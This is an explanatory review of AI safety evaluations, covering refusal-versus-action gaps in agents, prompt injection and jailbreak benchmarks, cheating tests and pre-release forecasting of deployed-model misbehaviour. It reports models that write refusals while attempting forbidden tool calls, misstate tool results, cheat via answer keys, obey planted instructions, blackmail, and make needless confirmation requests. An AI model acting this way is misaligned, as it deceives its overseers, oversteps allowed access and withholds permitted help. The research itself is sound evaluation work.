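GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused and in about 87% of the runs where it did not, so its refusals were of very little use in predicting its actions. κ between the two verdicts is only about 0.08. Refusals were a useful guide to the actions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same instructions but attempted a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused and in roughly half of the others.

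Another version of the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. All six models still produced GAP cases, 219 in total across about 4,500 runs (5%). How far to trust a refusal depends on the share of refusals, rather than of all runs, that were GAP cases. This ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused in only about 22% of its runs.

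### Why two separate rates are not enough

AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, scores refusals and completed harm in the same runs but does not report how often they occur together. The two rates alone only set limits on this overlap. If a share r of runs contains a refusal and a share f contains a forbidden action, then

max(0, r + f − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(r, f)

If an agent refuses in text in 50% of runs and takes the forbidden action in 50% of runs, it could be doing both in anywhere from 0 to 50% of runs. The two rates therefore don't show whether the agent always, sometimes or never takes the forbidden action in a run where it refuses.

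Higher rates narrow the range of possible overlap. If a model has 60% refusals and 80% completed harm, the overlap must be at least 40%, because the two rates add up to 140%. Cartagena and Teixeira give this example but wrongly say that the overlap could be close to zero. GPT-5.2's rates in the table, 35% and 84%, allow an overlap of 19% to 35%. The observed overlap was 28%, close to the 30% expected if its refusals and actions were unrelated.

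### The effect of the system prompt

GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral system prompt, 73% with the safety prompt and 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use, a range of 57 percentage points. Claude had the smallest range, 21 points, from 74% to 95%. With the neutral prompt, the other five models scored between 21% and 33%, so the system prompt mattered more than the choice among those five.

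Claude's 80% with the neutral prompt came largely from the 74% of runs in which it called no tool. In runs with at least one call, it avoided forbidden calls only 24% of the time, against 11% to 15% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that its lead mainly reflects avoiding tools rather than better judgement. But calling no tool is a good response to a request for forbidden data. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so runs with a call were almost certain to score badly.

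The conclusion is more convincing for DeepSeek. When the prompt encouraged it to use tools, the share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and its safe rate rose from 21% to 50%. That prompt is unlikely to have improved its judgement.

### Late refusals and other objections

The tools returned all their data to any caller, without the checks a real database would have. The system prompts mentioned that a call might be denied, so a model could reasonably expect other software to stop it. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, decided not to go along, and then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide. The benchmark counts this as a forbidden call whether or not the controls work. Its finding that blocking calls did not deter models is weak because a model learned about the block only after a forbidden attempt, which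 had already counted against it.

Two possible scoring errors matter less. The rule for detecting forbidden calls wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that asked for permitted data, though it wrongly flagged 14.2% for DeepSeek. The software found refusals by matching word patterns, such as "I cannot". When GPT-5.2 classified a sample of the replies, it agreed with the patterns 97.1% of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements it identified a refusal that the patterns had missed. The published GAP rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.

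The most serious problem is that Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final text, which a model writes after its tool calls. A model that opens a record, finds that it is private and declines to pass it on therefore gets the same score as one that writes a refusal while carrying out the forbidden action. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made a single forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira consider these cases hard to explain as exploration, but a model that looked once and then refused would produce the same pattern. A late refusal also limits the damage if the tool only reads data, but not if the tool has already sent the data elsewhere.

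Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show in *Before Retrieval Begins* that a model can refuse in text and call a tool in the same turn, which is evidence that late refusals do not explain every mismatch between the two. They gave seven open-weight models a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before it could see the page. The figure ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 47% for Mistral Nemo. The models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, so the result does not show how many of the 219 cases were late refusals.

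### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model that refuses a request in chat does with a similar request when it has tools. The study used 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Half of the sets were harmful, which gave 384 comparisons for each of five models. Claude Opus 5 classified the refusals, so the result does not depend on word patterns.

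The last column below follows from the published rates. It covers the requests that each model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

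Every model made unsafe tool calls less often on requests matching those it had refused in chat, so chat refusals have some predictive value. But they are a poor basis for comparing models. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, yet Qwen made unsafe calls for more than twice as large a share of the requests it had refused. Under added pressure, that share rose from 52% to 66%, the highest in the study. Command R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

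The versions with tools also named specific tools, so part of the difference could come from the wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the wording from that of the tools in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by changing one thing at a time for eight open-weight models. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools while instructing it to answer in prose lowered refusals by 6 to 39 percentage points. Adding an explicit instruction to act brought the total fall to between 16 and 84 points. Some of this fall may come from the scoring, since a language model judged the chat replies while software checked the tool calls.

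Their results give a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.24 between the models' refusal rates in chat and with tools, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.56 to 0.81. Eight models are too few to show whether the two rankings agree, and seven of them refused at least 89% of requests in chat, so most of the chat rates are close together.

### A weaker refusal signal

To look for the cause inside open-weight models, researchers can compare a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for harmful and harmless requests, and use the average difference as a refusal signal. Gupta and colleagues found that in four of the five models, all except Llama, this signal weakened when tools were present. In all five, a run with an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a safe run in 76% to 86% of comparisons.

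Restoring the signal to its level in chat stopped 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other models. Most of this reduction came from models making no call at all, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal therefore affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts, and it explains only part of the gap.

When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations. The activations apparently still reflected the harm, but the models' threshold for refusing was higher. One cause may be the format of the tool descriptions. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Agents usually receive tool descriptions in a structured code format. When Pan and colleagues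 rewrote them as plain text, three models regained between about half and four-fifths of the lost separation between harmful and harmless requests. They suggest that models learn during training to associate the code format with taking action.

### Whether refusal training carries over

Despite these gaps, training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its harmful actions through tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. After this training, harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still used the tool for at least 94% of harmless requests.

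The other four results are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, to 81%. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call markers. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once, using the same settings for all of them, so different settings might have worked better. The study shows that training on written refusals can carry over to tool calls, but not how often it does.

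### When counting tool calls misleads

Counting only forbidden tool calls misses the harm a model can do without a tool. In the same study, before the extra training, Mistral 7B called the web tool for only 8% of harmful requests, so it looked the safest of the seven models by this measure. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67% of its responses were harmful, the third-highest rate.

A lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with scientific agents built on them. GPT-6-Luna on its own explicitly refused 46% of harmful requests, and 2.7% of the requests succeeded. In DrugAgent, the same model explicitly refused 8.7%, and 1.3% succeeded. An agent can fail at a harmful task or give a useless answer without refusing.

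Refusal scores also don't measure whether an agent goes further than its task requires. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of two agents that complete the same task, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to the whole account. Neither refuses, so they get the same refusal score, even though the second took far more access than it needed. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, therefore measures unsafe actions, correct refusals and unnecessary refusals separately. It also counts how often an agent refuses at first and later complies.

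Developers can instead make refusals binding. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that first has the model judge each request using the plain-text tool descriptions. If the model judges the request unsafe, the software blocks the tools, so a refusal at this check means that the agent took no action. With the safeguard, the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6%.

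## Safety benchmarks against one another and against outside tests

Someone choosing a model for an agent can find dozens of safety scores, including refusal rates and counts of forbidden tool calls, such as those from the GAP benchmark, but may compare the candidates on only one. That is reasonable if other benchmarks would rank the models in roughly the same order. Two studies from 2026 checked whether they do.

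### What four benchmarks make a model do

The two studies drew mainly on four benchmarks of agent safety.

| Benchmark | The model's task | What raises the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Read a record of an agent's past actions and call it safe or unsafe | Correct verdicts |
| InjecAgent | Use tools for a user when a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions | Ignoring the attacker's instructions |
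| AgentHarm | Respond to a user who asks for a harmful task with several steps | Completing less of the task, whether by refusing or by failing |
| AgentDojo | Do ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace where some of the data contains an attacker's instructions | Leaving the attacker's goal unachieved |

R-Judge tests how a model reviews another agent's actions, while InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo test how the model itself acts. Those three also differ in scoring. InjecAgent applies fixed rules to the model's output, AgentHarm uses a language model as the grader, and AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated workplace after the model has acted.

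### Twelve models and Kendall's W

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on InjecAgent, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and a fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench. (ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a performance target and records whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to do so.) They measured the overall agreement with Kendall's W:

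W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n the number of models. Each model's ranks are added up, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. If every benchmark ranks the models identically, the totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If all the totals are equal, W is 0. When there are no ties, W also follows from the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, ρ̄:

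W = (1 + (m − 1)ρ̄) / m

Unrelated rankings therefore give a W of about 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks, and not 0.

Li and colleagues obtained a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2. Unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. But the test could easily miss weak agreement, because with 11 models W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.28.

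Some models' rankings reverse sharply between benchmarks. Grok 4.20 scored worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest misconduct rate on ODCV-Bench, 12%, but AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against it almost every time.

InjecAgent weakens the result because it hardly ranked the models. Ten of the 11 scored zero and the other scored 2%. Recalculating W from the published rates, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with or without InjecAgent, in both cases still below the average for unrelated rankings.

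GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent but practically none in AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test whether an agent obeys planted instructions. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo scores by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, but this does not explain why the same models resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Attack success on AgentDojo was calculated as 1 minus the benchmark's security score. Nothing in the paper shows a mistake in this calculation, but if the AgentDojo scores were reversed, W would be about 0.56 and the agreement between benchmarks would be significant (p ≈ 0.01). Someone should repeat the AgentDojo runs before relying on the finding that it is not.

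### A trade-off that vanished

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran all four benchmarks in the table on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five models have AgentDojo results, which is too few to compare, but 18 have results for the other three benchmarks.

In an early comparison of seven models, those that raised fewer false alarms on R-Judge appeared to be less safe on AgentHarm. The rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge *specificity*, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, was −0.64. With 18 models it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also shrank, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

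The sample is also small, at eighteen models. The 95% interval around the estimate of 0.02 runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.48, and leaving out one developer's models can move the estimate to −0.22 or 0.39.

The rankings differ, but it is harder to estimate how they are related. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the second least safe on InjecAgent and the worst on R-Judge specificity. The choice of test items is unlikely to explain this, because scores from random halves of each benchmark agreed closely (reliability of at least 0.96 for all three). Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

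### Whether benchmarks should agree

Wang and colleagues do not think this disagreement discredits any of the benchmarks, because recognising danger in a record, resisting planted instructions and refusing a harmful request are different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. This is a fair defence of each benchmark, but it also means that none of them measures safety in general. It implies too that two tests of the *same* behaviour should agree, which can be checked.

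Wang and colleagues compared the benchmarks with a separate jailbreak test of 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection, each written into three templates designed to get past a model's refusals. AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.72 with safety on this test across 19 models, after adjustment for general knowledge. The 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.97, allowing for similarities between models from the same developer. R-Judge specificity (−0.11) and InjecAgent (0.21) showed no clear relationship with safety on the jailbreak test.

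AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their correlation of 0.72 is evidence that AgentHarm measures this behaviour (Campbell and Fiske's convergent validity). AgentHarm correlated much more weakly with whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (0.13). The 0.72 correlation is also uncertain because two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both were very safe, the interval would include zero.

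Agreement can also break down when researchers test the same weakness in a different format. Cisco attacked 15 closed models from five companies in two ways: with single messages, and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase, build up context or adopt a role after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for the attacks:

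| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Someone using only the first column would choose GPT-5.4 over Opus 4.6 and Grok over Nova Micro, but the second column reverses both choices. The two orders are partly correlated (ρ = 0.6 for these five models), but five models picked out in a news report cannot represent all 15. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest of all for conversations, about 8%.

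An attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after one, so extra turns should never make a model safer. The lower rates for the Nova models must therefore come from other differences between the tests, such as the wording of the attacks or the harms they aimed at.

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a benchmark score applies only to the configuration tested. Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation.

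### How calling everything unsafe earns a good score

A ranking also depends on how a benchmark turns its results into a score. R-Judge's main score is F1, an average of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Suppose that a share π of the records are unsafe and a model calls every record unsafe without reading it. It catches all the unsafe records, so its sensitivity is 1. A share π of its warnings are correct, so its precision is π. Therefore

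F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The same fault affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records and caught roughly 55% of the unsafe ones, which gave it an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B called almost everything unsafe, so it caught nearly all the unsafe records but cleared only 4% of the harmless ones. Its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. A company choosing between them to monitor its agents would see almost the same score for both, but Llama would raise an alarm about nearly every harmless run.

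Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, separates these models clearly: o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama 0.52. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.50 whatever share of the records is unsafe, whereas its F1 would fall from 0.690 to 0.18 if only a tenth of them were. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the four counts behind the score (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives).

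Benchmarks that test a model's actions also have scoring problems. InjecAgent's usual score excludes runs with invalid output. Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Across all 300 cases, its resistance rate could be anywhere from 12%, if every invalid run counts as a successful attack, to 74%, if every one counts as safe behaviour.

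### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues showed that apparent progress on safety benchmarks is often hard to separate from gains in general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting such gains as progress in safety. For example, if a benchmark mainly rewards understanding long, complicated text, each new generation of models will score higher even if nobody has done any safety work.

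How closely R-Judge tracks general knowledge depends on the score used. Wang and colleagues found that its F1 score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, so by that measure R-Judge looks largely like a knowledge test. Specificity, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. A model needs some understanding to spot the danger in a record, but it can get perfect specificity by approving every record.

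The 2026 audit also compares capability with outcomes outside the safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, into one measure of knowledge. Models that scored higher on this measure did better at handling customers' requests in a simulated shop (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). The second correlation was uncertain, and it weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22. The audit therefore does not show that more capable models are generally safer or more dangerous.

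Three models with similar knowledge scores also differed widely in how well they avoided blackmail and leaks. The scores for this behaviour were 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V3, so a developer would learn little about it from the models' knowledge scores.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether scores on the safety benchmarks predict success in the simulated shop beyond what general knowledge predicts. They detected no link for any of the three benchmarks, and the largest correlation was −0.23, for AgentHarm. But a study of about this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is at least about 0.62, so it could have missed a moderate link. For instance, models may still score well on AgentHarm partly because they are poor agents.

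A model may score as safe on AgentHarm because it lacks capability, which would be the reverse of safetywashing. AgentHarm gives the same credit for failing at a harmful task as for refusing it, and its safest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 30% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Incompetence probably doesn't fully explain the ranking, though. When a different grader counted refusals instead of completed harm, the results correlated at 0.69 with the original scores, and the correlation with the jailbreak test remained strong (0.67).

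Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 reported only safety scores. Reporting ordinary task performance as well would help readers tell a cautious agent from an incapable one.

### The audit of HarmBench

Even a benchmark meant to measure a single behaviour may measure several. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run from Stanford, averages five benchmarks into one score, and four of them concern harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether these four measure one tendency to refuse. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so the scores barely distinguish the models. They therefore focused on HarmBench, where the average was 67%, using results for 81 models on 398 items.

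The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. A basic version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability. If HarmBench measures one thing, a single θ for each model should be enough to predict that model's answers. Stewart and colleagues compared this with giving each model three values of θ, one each for direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted both versions to 80% of the results and predicted the rest.

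Using three values worked better than using one in every trial. The average log-loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened, was 0.258 with three values and 0.322 for the best version with one. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 77% and 72% for the actual results.

Copyright items are the main reason. A model's θ for direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its θ for scenarios but at only 0.45 with its θ for copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it judges the request harmful.

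In a hypothetical example, one model refuses all 298 dangerous requests but reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts. Another reproduces none of the texts but complies with 100 of the dangerous requests. Both pass 298 of 398 items, so they get the same HarmBench score and rank equally.

Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios still improved the predictions in all five trials, but only slightly (log-loss was 0.278 with the separation and 0.293 without it). So a HarmBench score that left out copyright would come much closer to measuring a single tendency, but still wouldn't quite do so.

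Stewart and colleagues also found 13 items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed differently even when their overall tendency to refuse was the same. When they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one item remained. Most of the differences may therefore have arisen because the single overall score mixed the three kinds. The finer matching may also have hidden real differences between the companies, because it used scores from the same items being tested.

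The audit covers HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two language models grade every answer and an answer passes only if both give it a perfect mark. HarmBench's original grading method might produce a different pattern.

### Why adding up more benchmarks does not solve the problem

An average over many benchmarks would be less sensitive to the faults of any one, but someone has to decide how much weight each gets. Those weights are arbitrary without an estimate of the harm behind each failure. In the review of 210 safety benchmarks mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues judge benchmarks partly on whether they turn results into an estimate of risk. They also judge how much of the intended concept the benchmarks cover and whether they measure what they claim to. The HarmBench audit concerns the last of these.

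Most of the 210 benchmarks did not distinguish harms by severity, and only two of the 40 agent benchmarks in Li and colleagues' newer collection used a severity-weighted score. Li and colleagues point out that a benchmark is of little practical use if it treats an unnecessary notification like a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account. An equal-weight average of benchmarks would have the same problem, because it would ignore differences in severity between them.

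### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan keeps its results separate. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. Three of the newest models have results on the same three tests, and lower is better on each:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
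|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Jailbreaks for help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order on all three tests. Unrelated tests would agree like this one time in 36, so the result is some evidence that the scores are correlated, at least among these models. But the chemical and biological tests use the same kind of attack, and two of the models come from the same family. The cheating result is more interesting because it concerns a different behaviour.

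Results for Google's models also vary by test. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted planted instructions best, while the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. These published extremes show the risk of judging a developer by one of its models, but because they come from different models, they don't show that any single model did well on one test and badly on another.

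On one benchmark, planted instructions compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases, the worst result of any model tested. It was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public competition in November, where 4,508 people attacked the models. The competition is closer to an outside test than a second benchmark would be, because participants could invent and adapt their own attacks. However, Gray Swan ran both tests and also uses attacks from its competitions in its evaluations.

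The tracker's percentages are not on one scale. The weapons tests give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas the figures for planted instructions give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks does. If attempts were independent, a success rate of p would become

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

after 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on the chemical test would rise to about 59%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% to about 19%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and some requests are harder than others, so these figures only illustrate the difference in units. Averaging the published percentages would give far more weight to whichever tests allow more attempts.

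The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provides an outside comparison with CheatBench, which measures how often agents cheat by taking shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39%. Grok and Gemini models scored 78% and 75% respectively.

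Gray Swan's cheating test also gave Opus 5.5 a low rate (4.1%), and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash high ones (50.9% and 62.8%). The tests agree less near the top of the rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic models took Gray Swan's first seven places, while a Meta model came second on CheatBench. This could be because the two tests covered different model versions. The rates differ more clearly, since the same Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often on one test as on the other. A buyer could reasonably use either test to avoid the worst models, but couldn't tell from either percentage how often Opus 5.5 would cheat on their own tasks.

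## Pre-release tests against behaviour in deployment

Developers have records of what people asked their earlier models, which can give them a more representative sample of ordinary use than a benchmark does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations through newer models to forecast how often those models would misbehave after release. The OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four of the company's GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

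### Replaying old conversations

The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up that imitates ChatGPT.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
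4. Have a grader label each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

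For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
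| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common in deployment as the simulation had forecast. But the simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would roughly triple.

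### Whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI's usual pre-release test for disallowed content uses "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that failure rates on these prompts do not represent those in ordinary traffic. The rates could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, so Williams and colleagues used them as a comparison.

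The comparison covered changes between successive models in nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulated rate also fell, but the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A model can get worse on the conversations that earlier models handled badly while improving on the much larger number that they handled well.

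Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions were ties. No model gave an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change. Without the ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a difference too small to mean much. Always predicting a rise would have been right in 8 of all 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

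Developers don't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they have to act on all the forecasts. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, forecasts from the simulation were right in 20 and forecasts from the challenging prompts in 16.

### Whether the forecast rate is right

Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and actual rates for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 60 pairs had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

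These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that put the common kinds above the rare ones would correlate well with them. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and actual rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87, also with a median error of about 1.5.

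The researchers had planned a formal test of the simulation against this "no change" forecast, and the simulation did not pass (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate than the forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly less accurate on average. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but not this result.

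The simulation may still be useful. The test's scoring rule gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, and the average would have favoured the simulation without one category, in which the model presents as true something its reasoning indicates is not. The simulation was also more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly inevitable, because a forecast of no change does well when rates change little.

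The simulation gave more accurate rates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Failure rates on the challenging prompts don't directly predict rates in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues converted them by fitting a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models. The resulting estimates were sometimes far off. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4.

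The p-values also depend on which version of the forecasts one scores. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before any of the conversations used for scoring took place. It improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures.

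| Version | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The team deserves credit for correcting both mistakes, which had favoured the simulation. But only the first forecasts were made before the outcomes existed, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory.

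### Test environment or change of users

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, this time with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Let A be the actual rate, F the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, and R the rate in the repeated simulation. Then

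A/F = (A/R) × (R/F)

A and R involve the same model and the same kind of conversations, so A/R measures the error from the test environment. R and F come from the same model and environment, so R/F measures the effect of the change in conversations.

Suppose the actual rate is 40 per 100,000, the repeated simulation gives 20 and the forecast was 30. The environment halves the measured rate, and using old conversations instead of new ones raises it by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

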